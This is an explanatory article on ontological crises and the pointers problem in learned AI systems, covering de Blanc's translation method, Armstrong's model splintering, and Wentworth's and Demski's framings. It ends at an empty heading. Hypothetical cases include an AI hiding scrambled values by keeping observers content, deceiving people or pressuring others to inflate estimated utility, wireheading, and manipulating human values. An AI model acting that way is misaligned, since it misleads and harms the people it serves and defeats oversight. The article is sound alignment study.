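# Ontological crises and the pointers problem in learned AI systems

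## Agents with a separate utility function, and systems that are trained

Ontological crises and the pointers problem are theoretical problems in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Both start from the idea that values refer to things in a model of the world. An agent undergoes an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model but its values still refer to things that only the old one contained. The pointers problem arises when people want a machine to serve their values. They care about things in their own model, such as happiness or the health of a forest, and have to find what corresponds to these, if anything does, in the world or in the machine's model.

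Both problems are easiest to state for an idealised agent that keeps its beliefs and its values in separate parts. Most current AI systems are instead large neural networks that developers train without designating any part as the beliefs or the values. The two problems might arise in such a system in the same form, disappear, or arise in a different part of it. To find out which, we need to separate each problem's assumptions about the person from its assumptions about the machine.

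### The modular agent

A modular agent has an identifiable world model and utility function, and a planner that uses both. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe this idealised agent in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

The world model represents the agent's surroundings and how they change, and the agent uses it to predict. The taxi needs one because it cannot see around the large truck in front. The model covers both how things develop on their own (an overtaking car will soon be closer) and what the agent's actions do (turning the wheel clockwise sends the taxi to the right). In *World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write the model as a probability distribution, p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ). It gives the probability of each next state, next observation o and reward r, given the state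 s and the action a at time t. Including reward in the predictions is common in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding what they do. A strictly modular agent instead scores outcomes with a separate part, the utility function, which assigns each state or outcome a number that is higher the more it is preferred.

One cycle of the agent runs as follows. An observation comes in and the agent updates its world model, ideally by Bayes's rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. The planner then takes each available action in turn and uses the model to work out the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The utility function gives every outcome its number. For each action the planner averages these numbers, weighting each by its probability, and the agent performs the action with the highest average. That average is the action's expected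 utility:

EU(a) = Σₒ Pₐ(o) · U(o)

Here Pₐ(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has a utility of 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, which has a utility of 0, and otherwise stays dry and unencumbered, which has a utility of 10.

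EU(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker takes the umbrella. In a modular agent, the 0.6 probability of rain comes from the world model. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, and that dark clouds appear on 70% of the mornings before rain and on 20% of the mornings before dry weather. When the walker looks out and sees dark clouds, the probability of rain becomes, by Bayes's rule, (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6. Before the walker looked out, the expected utility was 7 for leaving the umbrella and 5 for taking it. Seeing the clouds reversed the choice by changing the probability of rain, without changing the utilities.

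The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If being dry but encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2 and being dry and free 8, the ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The only changes that never affect a choice are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them. Anyone who carries a utility function over to a new set of outcomes therefore has to preserve the relative sizes of the differences between utilities as well as their ranking.

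The planner passes outcomes to the utility function in the world model's terms, here "wet", "dry" and "encumbered". A model's ontology is the set of states, objects and variables it uses to describe the world. A utility function that scores only those three kinds of outcome can't score an outcome described in other terms, so an ontological crisis occurs when the model's ontology changes.

Keeping the parts separate lets a designer send the taxi somewhere else by changing its destination. Russell and Norvig contrast this with a reflex agent, which uses fixed rules to map what it senses directly to actions. Its rules about when to turn work for only one destination, so the designer would have to replace them all. Beliefs and values can also fail separately. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes a pizza-delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the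 delivery point. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, even though its goal may be correct.

### Latent variables

Much of a world model consists of latent variables, which are inferred from observations and never observed directly. For example, a woman gives her friend a scarf, he smiles, and she infers that he is happy. His happiness is a latent variable in her model. The smile is evidence of it because happy people smile more often than unhappy people do. Polite people smile too, so she also considers his tone of voice and whether he is wearing the scarf the following week. Her model includes whether he liked the present, which she can't observe, because his liking it would explain all of these observations.

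Machine-learning systems that build world models do something similar. Zidan and colleagues explain that when a system can observe everything relevant, the state in its model may be the true state of the environment. Otherwise, it must infer a latent state from its past observations and actions. Some latent variables stand for physical quantities that someone could measure with enough effort. Others, such as business confidence or quality of life, group many observations together because this helps with prediction, and it is less clear what in the world they refer to.

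The woman in the example wants her friend to be happy, and she would care little about a smile he gave out of politeness. If a utility function describes her values at all, its input is the latent variable, her friend's happiness. The pointers problem arises because a machine built to serve her would need something in its own model that represents that happiness, not just the smile.

### What training changes

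A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that stay fixed after training. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes for each input, such as a sentence or a camera image. A pattern of activations that carries information about a property, such as the language of a text, is an internal representation of that property. A trained policy is a learned mapping from inputs to actions or text, with no part designated as a world model or utility function.

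Training sets a network's weights. Something outside the network scores its outputs, for example by how well they predicted the next word, whether they won a game, or how highly a human rated them. The resulting loss, reward or rating is the training signal, and the person or system whose judgements supply it is the overseer. A learning algorithm uses the signal to adjust the weights slightly, many times over. General-purpose models first learn from very large datasets and then go through further rounds called post-training, which often use human ratings and rewards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

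A policy with a single weight w can show how a reward changes a trained system. Suppose the policy takes the umbrella on a cloudy morning with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 50% when w = 0. It takes the umbrella, and the trainer gives a reward of 1. REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, then adds to w the product of the reward, a step size, and the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability increases with w. At w = 0 that rate is 0.5, so with a step size of 1, w rises to 0.5 and the probability of taking the umbrella on the next cloudy morning rises to about 62%. The new weight makes the policy more likely to take the umbrella, but it doesn't represent the chance of rain or the value of staying dry, and the policy keeps no record of the reward.

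Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that in model-based reinforcement learning the designers decide where the world model is. Model-free algorithms include no explicit model, yet networks trained with them sometimes develop what look like internal maps of their surroundings. The paper's proposed definition of a world model requires only that a network represent the current state of the world in a way that a suitably simple function can read off. The network does not have to predict what an action would do, so it could meet the definition and still lack the kind of model that a planner needs.

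### Reward and goals

The umbrella policy never had access to its reward as a quantity it could seek. Russell and Norvig make a related point about learning agents in general. A chess program may receive the information that it has checkmated its opponent, but that information does not indicate that checkmate is good. A separate component, the critic, judges success by a fixed performance standard. Russell and Norvig place this standard conceptually outside the agent so that the agent cannot change it to fit its own behaviour.

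Alex Turner drew a stronger conclusion in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the reward strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and grasping trash. The robot hasn't been acting for the sake of the button, so there is little reason to expect the button to become its goal. Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, and accepted that reward can be an agent's target in some cases.

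Turner later gave up one of the supporting arguments in his 2022 essay. He had assumed that a system has no concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. But a language model already has the concept from its earlier training, so it may also contain computations aimed at reward that the algorithm could strengthen. In his review of the essay, Turner considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. Even with this correction, knowing which reward a developer used is not enough to determine which goal, if any, the network represents.

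In simple games, trained agents can act competently while failing at the intended task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent that learned to reach a coin in a fixed position. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent could still navigate competently, but to the wrong place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a task in which a mouse should reach a piece of cheese but may learn to go to the corner of the maze instead. The researchers wrote a second reward function that rewarded reaching the corner, and used it only to score the finished policies, not to train them. The results suggested that policies that failed at the intended task were still capable enough to pursue the corner. Neither experiment establishes that the network represents "reach the corner" as a goal, since a set of habits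 for moving in the right direction could produce the same behavior.

### Describing choices and describing mechanisms

That last doubt applies to utility functions generally. According to Russell and Norvig, every rational agent's behaviour can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. They also describe a vacuum cleaner, in a world of two squares, whose program is rational but contains no utility function. It cleans the square it is on if that square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. An observer can still predict its behaviour from a utility function that rewards clean squares. This is an as-if utility function, meaning that it describes the system's choices without implying that the system computes it.

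Mathematicians and economists have proved representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one action to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers object to reading more into these theorems, because an agent may fit this description without having those probabilities and utilities. The same agent also fits other descriptions, including some on which it does not maximise expected utility.

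Even within expected utility theory, a few choices are compatible with many combinations of probabilities and utilities. The walker who takes the umbrella may think rain 60% likely and rate getting wet at 0. Or the walker may think rain only 30% likely but rate getting wet at −20, since leaving the umbrella is then worth 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 10 = 1, which is less than the 5 for taking it. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a sufficiently rich set of preferences does determine a single probability function, along with a utility function up to scale and zero point. But his theorem requires preferences over an implausibly large range of acts, including one that would bring everyone total bliss even in a world where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

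Writers on AI differ over which kind of description they mean. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), which applies the economics of incentives to AI systems, allows a system's preferences to be read either literally, as whatever training has reinforced, or as only a compact account of its stable choices. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) draws a similar distinction for beliefs. An observer may credit a system with beliefs because doing so helps explain how it adapts, while a representationalist requires the system to have certain internal representations.

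Examining the inside of a network does not automatically reveal its goals either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds difficulties with attributing goals from behaviour and from activations. A record of tennis victories is compatible with the goal of winning, but also with the goal of winning by some margin or in under a certain number of minutes. Researchers who inspect activations instead have to decide beforehand which activations would count as a goal. In one study that the paper criticises, researchers trained classifiers to distinguish networks that had learned from sparse training signals from those that had learned from dense ones, and took sparsity as the mark of goal-directedness.

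## Ontological crises and how a utility function might be translated

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc worked out what happens when a modular agent replaces its world model but keeps its old utility function. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), Pärnpuu credits him with the first definition of the problem.

De Blanc's opening example is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function can take the movements of atoms as its input. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can still predict the results of each action, but its utility function can't assign a value to any of them.

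An agent with a fixed ontology would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc thinks it would not be very powerful. He also doesn't want to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs. These stay the same when the model changes, but they are only a proxy for what the agent's builders want done in the world. He proposes that a programmer assign utilities by hand in an ontology the programmer understands, and that a systematic procedure translate them into other ontologies. In practice the agent might spread its belief over many ontologies, and the procedure would supply a utility function for each before the agent was switched on. The paper considers only two, an old ontology O₀ and a new one O₁.

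### Finite state models

De Blanc limits the method to finite state models, which have a finite set of latent states. At each time step, the agent acts, the model enters a new state, and the agent receives an observation. The new state depends only on the action and the previous state, and the observation depends only on the current state. Both can be partly random.

Two kinds of matrix specify the model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that x leads from state j to state i. (The x is a label, not an exponent.) The output matrix A gives the probability of each possible observation (row) in each state (column). A subscript shows which ontology a matrix belongs to, so T₀ˣ describes action x in the old ontology and T₁ˣ in the new one. De Blanc assumes that the agent has the same actions and possible observations in both.

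### Mapping new states to old ones

The utility function U already gives a number to every state in O₀. To evaluate a state in O₁, the agent therefore has to find the old state or states that it corresponds to. De Blanc calls this map φ. It runs from the new ontology to the old one, and it is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new utility function is U∘φ, or "φ, then U":

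(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ · U(i)

Here φᵢⱼ is the probability that φ assigns to old state i, given new state j. Like expected utility, the result is an average weighted by probability.

Any φ would produce a utility function, so the difficulty is choosing a good one. De Blanc sets three requirements. First, φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. Second, if the models are isomorphic (identical except for those labels), φ should match each state with its counterpart. Third, if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be such a matching. The third matters most in practice, since an agent has no need to change to an isomorphic model. De Blanc expects it to apply because both ontologies model the same reality and so should resemble each other.

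To quantify "nearly", de Blanc uses bisimulation, an idea from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can simulate the other, step by step. Since φ only maps new states to old ones, he adds a second stochastic map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. To predict the effect of action x in the new ontology using the old one, the agent translates the new state into old states with φ, applies T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and likewise φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The two models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

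The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a true probability distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i))

It is zero when the two are the same and grows as Q gives less probability to what actually happens. For a fair coin that someone believes lands heads 75% of the time, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25), or about 0.14. It becomes infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. To compare two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are those that minimise this total:

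Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible. The version here follows the paper's verbal description.)

This total does not include the utility function U. The procedure selects the map that best preserves predictions, and a mismatch counts the same whether it concerns something the agent values or something the agent is indifferent to.

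### The corridor

De Blanc tested the criterion on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The natural answer is that the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc says one could perhaps send it to the cell just before the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent had thought, but he finds any other answer counterintuitive.

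His program used hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. This can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a better solution exists elsewhere, and the program found several of these. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
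| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells match the old end cells. The new middle cell has no exact counterpart because it is two steps from both ends, while old cell 2 is one step from the left end and two from the right, and old cell 3 is the reverse. φ therefore divides the middle cell almost equally between old cells 2 and 3. The old utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and U∘φ gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent correctly goes to the right end.

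The match is rougher as a simulation. An agent that moves right from the new middle cell should reach new cell 4, but when the move is simulated through the old ontology, de Blanc's matrices give that cell a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. De Blanc also describes φ⁻¹φ, which translates a new state into the old ontology and back, as close to leaving everything unchanged. That overstates the match for the middle cell, which returns to itself with a probability of 0.276. None of this affects the result, because the agent cares only about the right end, which φ maps correctly.

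De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only one class of ontologies and is computationally intractable for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and agents whose sensors or motors change. So the method can't yet be applied to the temperature agent, whose old and new physics are both far from small finite state models. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, raises the concern that writers on the subject usually pick examples where it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The corridor is one of these, so the criterion's success there is only weak evidence about how it would do in cases where nobody knows the answer.

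### Filling in the values between old states

Much of the later discussion took place on the online forum LessWrong. Its index page for the subject, *Ontological Crisis*, lists contributions by Thomas Colthurst, Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai.

The smaller of Colthurst's two quibbles with de Blanc's solution is that an agent shouldn't need to construct φ from scratch. The evidence that leads a scientist to adopt a new theory usually also shows how the old quantities relate to the new ones. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities as well as a new range of possible velocities. This argument is plausible when the agent changes its theory for reasons it can inspect, and using that evidence to construct φ would avoid the intractable search.

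His larger quibble is that U∘φ might be well-defined and still be the wrong utility function. Suppose a robot thinks a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and assigns each a utility equal to its number. It then learns that the line really has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99, with ten new positions for each old one. Under U∘φ, positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4 and position 50 is worth 5. The robot wanted to get as far along the line as it could, but U∘φ gives it no reason to prefer 49 to 41.

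Colthurst would rather have utility rise smoothly. He proposes starting with a prior over utility functions, which assigns each function a plausibility before any utilities are known. The robot then picks the most plausible function for which the average utility of the new positions that came from each old position equals that old position's utility. A function that starts at −0.45 and rises by 0.1 with each new position meets this condition exactly.

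A reader replied that φ is stochastic in de Blanc's paper, so the translated utilities need not form a staircase. The corridor example partly supports this. If the four old cells had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the φ in the table would give the five new ones 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The middle cell gets a sensible intermediate value, but the steps between cells, which were all 1, are now 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and this can change the agent's choices. The old agent was indifferent between standing in cell 3 and a coin toss between the cells on either side of it. The new agent prefers a coin toss between the cells on either side of new cell 4 to standing in cell 4 itself, because the toss has an expected utility of 2.25 and the cell has a utility of 2. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the agent valued distance, the order of the cells or something else, and the four original utilities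 are not enough to tell which.

Colthurst's prior is supposed to settle how the utility function is translated. It comes from what he calls "meta-preferences", such as preferences for smooth, symmetrical or simple utility functions, though he admits that the name does not explain how to construct them. In one of his examples, a robot that is cautious about gambling with resource X discovers resource Y. Unless it learns that X and Y are interchangeable, only a meta-preference could make it equally cautious about Y. His proposal therefore repairs some translations, but it requires the designer to supply more information about values, which de Blanc had hoped to avoid.

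### Model splintering

Armstrong's "model splintering" addresses cases in which an old concept has several possible successors. In *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong lists physical theories from Aristotle's elements through Newton's forces to the infinite-dimensional spaces of quantum theory. He also gives the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who is a Yugoslav nationalist. The person's strong preferences do not determine which loyalty should take priority if Croatia and Yugoslavia separate.

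His formal model has three parts: a set of features F, a set of environments E in which the model is meant to work, and a probability distribution Q for predicting some features from others. A refinement is a new model that covers at least the same environments and predicts at least as well. A map q takes environments in the new model to the corresponding ones in the old model. For instance, the ideal gas law uses pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. The van der Waals equation also uses the volume that a mole of the gas's molecules takes up, so a litre of gas in the old model corresponds to several environments in the new one, such as a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen.

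Let R be a reward function on the old model. Armstrong calls a new reward function R* a refactoring of R if R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every new environment e that has an old counterpart. This is the same composition as de Blanc's U∘φ, with q in place of φ. But the new model may contain environments with no old counterpart, where the equation doesn't constrain R*. The reward function splinters if several natural refactorings disagree.

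Armstrong borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a factory sorts "rubes", which are smooth red cubes, from "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs that glow in the dark. A human rewards a machine for counting rubes, which the human identifies by colour alone. The machine also detects shape, texture and glow. It could add 1 point for a cube, 0.5 for a smooth surface and 0.5 for not glowing, and subtract 1 for being red. An ordinary rube would then score 1 and an ordinary blegg 0, as the human wants. But redness, the only feature the human used, lowers an object's score, so a glowing, furry red egg would score −1.

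More detail does not always cause splintering. If the machine learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, but every reddish-purple object is still a smooth, dark cube, all the sensible ways of counting rubes continue to give the same total.

The corridor example shows what Armstrong's approach adds to de Blanc's. If the new middle cell had to be assigned to a single old cell, old cell 2 and old cell 3 would be equally justified choices. The choice makes no difference to an agent that wants to be at the right end, but for an agent that wants to stand in old cell 3, the middle cell is worth 0 if assigned to old cell 2 and 1 if assigned to old cell 3. De Blanc's φ would give the middle cell a value of 0.496, and the agent would carry on. Armstrong would have the agent treat the disagreement between the two assignments as a reason to act conservatively or ask a person.

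He also argues that an agent only needs to manage each change from one imperfect model to the next, and doesn't need values that work in every possible universe. This makes the task smaller, but it still depends heavily on what "natural" means. Without that restriction, even a rule that counts every red object except one particular cube would qualify as a refactoring, and nearly every reward function would splinter. Armstrong's definition relies on simplicity and approximate equality, and he acknowledges that it contains many vague terms. Neither his proposal nor Colthurst's meta-preferences supplies the standard it needs for judging which ways of extending values are good.

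### When translation fails

In 2011, a few months after de Blanc's paper, Armstrong distinguished five possible outcomes if an AI underwent an ontological crisis and a method like de Blanc's failed.

| Result of the crisis | Danger | Armstrong's comment |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't understand the world | None | Very unlikely |
| Its utility function becomes scrambled and it can't affect the result | Low | Likelihood uncertain |
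| Its utility function becomes scrambled and it can affect the result | Very high | People may notice the change |
| The old utility function remains, with a lot of noise | Maximal | The change is hard to notice |
| The old utility function remains, with a little noise | High | Some safety precautions may still work |

Armstrong thinks the first outcome is unlikely because the AI's own observations and reasoning would have caused the change of model. The second could occur if the new utilities depended on tiny physical details that the AI could not control. Every action would then have the same expected utility, so he expects the AI would become inactive. He considers a noisy copy of the old values a greater concern than a complete scramble because people would have more trouble spotting it.

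Readers disputed the reassuring rows. One argued that an AI with very little influence over its utility would still work towards the unlikely situations in which it had some, perhaps by gathering resources. Armstrong answered that he meant no influence at all. Another pointed out that parts of the AI, such as a system for managing memory, might continue their own narrow tasks after the overall goal had stopped guiding its actions. There was also an objection that a capable AI with scrambled values would have reason to keep its human observers content, so the change might be no easier to notice than a subtle one. The ratings explain why a failed translation might matter, but not how to avoid one. They are judgements about imagined systems, and Armstrong offers no experiments to support them.

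### Crises in people

De Blanc suggested finding out how humans reinterpret their values when their ontologies change. Wei Dai took up the question in 2012 and concluded that we mostly don't reinterpret our values. He imagines a robot that models the world as everyday objects and collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the inputs it was designed for, and the robot crashes.

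People have learned the same physics and can still apply their values. According to Dai, this is because we still apply them to a model in which oneself, other people and inanimate matter are basic kinds of thing. We use physics only for particular purposes, such as improving certain predictions. We can care about someone in pain without first deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai doubts that this will be enough in a future where a person might have a vast number of copies or merge with other minds, because "oneself" and "other people" would no longer refer to anything definite.

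LessWrong's index page presents a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Pärnpuu uses a similar case: a woman stops believing in God but finds a secular reason to keep helping the poor. Dai replies that the new ontology is the old one without gods, so the crisis is not very severe. However, the size of the change in ontology may be a poor guide to the severity of the crisis. One reader imagined a person who puts avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. Once God is removed from this person's model, preferences that had almost never made a difference would determine everything the person does.

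One reply to Dai's pessimism is that our values already apply, in a sense, to the physical world. Some process derives our everyday model of objects and people from the world, and another derives our values from that model. Composing the two gives a map from the physical world to judgements of value, which has the same form as U∘φ, with the human mind supplying φ. This works well for familiar situations, but our minds may have no settled way to turn a world of merged or copied people into persons with interests.

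Dai also considers that there may be no acceptable translation. Evolution assembled our everyday model piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to connect it with physics. De Blanc's procedure doesn't allow for this outcome. It must assign every new state a distribution over old states, and hill-climbing always returns the best map it has found, however poor. A high remaining divergence would be a warning, but de Blanc sets no level at which the agent should conclude that its goal has no counterpart. Pärnpuu separates such "warrantless goals" from cases where a model becomes more detailed or where the context changes. His example is a system that has the goal of finding his sister and then learns that he has none.

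## The pointers problem and values over latent variables

An agent in an ontological crisis has to carry its values over to a new model of the world. People face a similar task when they want a machine that models the world differently to act on their values. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this is hard even if the person is ideally rational. He called it the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI, except AI that purely imitates people.

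### A rational agent in place of a person

Wentworth represents the person as a Bayesian agent that maximises expected utility. Its world model is a network of variables, X, with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent chooses the action x that maximises

E[u(X) | do(Xₐ = x)]

Here u is the utility function, E is expected value, and "do" means the agent itself sets the action variable Xₐ to x. Setting a variable differs from observing it. For example, seeing people carry umbrellas is evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas does not make rain more likely.

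A complete model of the world would not fit in anyone's head, so the agent evaluates its model lazily. It stores a compact recipe for generating variables and calculates only those relevant to the question at hand, just as a computer program can define an infinite list and calculate only the entries it needs. The agent can evaluate its utility function lazily too. Suppose that u is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + …, with one term for the happiness of each person in the world, and that a decision affects only X₃. The agent can choose by comparing f(X₃) under each option, without calculating the sum. So someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger.

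Wentworth's key assumption is that most of the variables in our world model are latent, including the trees, cars and people we care about. Even atoms are latent, since a video of a tree doesn't determine where each of its atoms is. The inputs to the utility function are therefore mostly latent.

### Actual states and estimates

People want what they value to actually be the case, whatever they come to believe. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If a technician removed the plaque at the last minute, we might never find out, but we would still have wanted it on board. In the notation above, E[u(X)] is the person's estimate of u(X), but the person wants u(X) itself to be high. An AI that raised the estimate by deceiving the person would not have helped.

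However, the variables in X belong to the person's model. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and does not merely want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world determines that variable's value, so it is unclear what the "actual" u(X) would be.

This puts an AI in a dilemma. If it plans with the person's model, it inherits the model's mistakes, but a better model may lack the inputs to the person's utility function. Improving the AI's model doesn't remove the dilemma, because the AI's designers can't control the model in the person's head.

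Wentworth defines the pointers problem as the question of which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another world model correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model. He also asks what "correspond" means and how to turn the correspondence into an objective for an AI. The definition mentions functions because one latent variable may match a combination of many others, as the temperature of a gas matches the average kinetic energy of its molecules. The problem gets its name because latent variables feel, to the agent, like pointers to real objects.

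Some of them do seem to have counterparts. An alien with a very different world model could still notice that trees resemble each other and that examining one gives information about the rest. Wentworth has since tried to establish when a concept reflects the structure of the world in this way. In *The Plan* (2025), he uses the example of a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict anything. That holds for any observer. The theory is unfinished. A reader objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind. If so, the theory would cover gases and trees but not some of the things people value most.

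### What goes wrong without a solution

Wentworth gives several cases in which an AI tries to learn a person's values and fails. In one, the AI shows the person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of the worlds has a genocide in a country that gets little attention. The AI has no reason to include evidence of the genocide unless it already knows that this matters, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The person gives low rankings to some other worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the AI concludes that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

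The AI has optimised the person's estimate of utility, including whatever distorts it. Wentworth adds that this diagnosis already assumes a solution to the pointers problem, since an estimate can be wrong only if the quantity it estimates has an actual value.

The AI could instead describe the actions open to it and ask the person to rank them. It would then choose the action with the highest expected utility under the person's model, which is the only place u is defined. This would work for a person with unlimited computing power, an accurate model and a clear idea of where the AI's actions fit into it. Real people can't predict all the effects of an action, and even if they could, their models might give wrong predictions. Some actions may not fit into the model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. "Accurate" is also hard to define here. We normally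 judge a model by how well it predicts observations, but the AI needs the person's model to be right about latent variables, which may not correspond to anything in the world.

Watching what people do is no better, because we cannot learn from a person's choices how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices will never affect. In a comment on the post, Wentworth showed that the difficulty extends to things the person can affect. For any utility function over latent variables, there is another that depends only on actions and observations and leads to exactly the same behaviour.

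The friend with the scarf can serve as an example. Suppose the woman thinks the scarf has a 50% chance of making him happy, and that he would smile with probability 0.9 if happy and 0.3 if not. If her utility is 1 when he is happy and 0 otherwise, giving the scarf has an expected utility of 0.5. The twin function assigns 0.75 to giving the scarf and seeing a smile, because that is the probability that he is happy in that case. It assigns 0.125 to giving the scarf and seeing no smile. She expects a smile with probability 0.6, so the expected utility is again

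0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5

The same construction works for every other action, so nobody could tell from her choices which function she has. But the difference matters to an AI acting for her. If it adopted the twin, it could give her friend the scarf and then pressure him into smiling, which would raise the score to 0.75 without making him happier.

### Five problems under one name

These cases fail for different reasons, which Abram Demski separated in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). Wentworth had taken the problem's name from Demski's earlier posts.

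| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | What would it mean for people to evaluate options better than they can now? |
| Compressed pointers | How could a small amount of information direct a system to learn human values? |
| Identifiability | Which of the many sets of values that fit a person's behaviour are the person's own? |
| Ontology mismatch | How can an AI act on values that refer to variables its model lacks? |
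| Wireheading and manipulation | How can designers avoid giving an AI reasons to tamper with its reward or with people's values? |

Goodhart's law underlies all five, and Demski takes it to imply that an approximate version of someone's values is almost never good enough to optimise. He reads Wentworth's post as mainly about ontology mismatch and partly about amplification. The hidden genocide example is largely an amplification problem, since a person who could inspect the whole world would rank it correctly.

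One proposal for amplification is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. The amplified opinion is the one that would win under ideal conditions. Wentworth replied to Demski that "evaluating our values more precisely" is a slightly misleading description of the goal, because people never evaluate their values as a whole. They compare actions that differ in a few simple ways, so amplification should help them compare actions that differ in complicated ways.

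A compressed pointer would let an AI aim to cooperate with people before it knows much about what they want. For example, designers might train it to predict human behaviour with a model that separates a person's values, beliefs and irrational habits, and then have it serve those values. But Demski cites Armstrong's result that this separation is not identifiable from behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations. Someone who takes an umbrella may be competently trying to stay dry, or trying to get wet and always choosing the worst means. Armstrong proposes giving the AI some of the assumptions that people use to understand one another.

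An AI wireheads if it seizes control of its own reward. Demski considers this the easy version of the problem. Designers can have the planner score each plan's predicted results with its current utility function, so that a plan to seize the reward button has no special appeal. It is harder to stop an AI that is still uncertain about human values from changing those values into ones that are easier to satisfy. The AI could serve only the values the person has at the moment, which removes the incentive to change them, but then its goal shifts whenever the person's values do.

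Gunnar Zarncke's overview *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes* (2026) still lists the pointers problem as open. It also separates out the question of whom or what the values apply to, and whether that still holds when the representation changes.

### Curing depression without the concept

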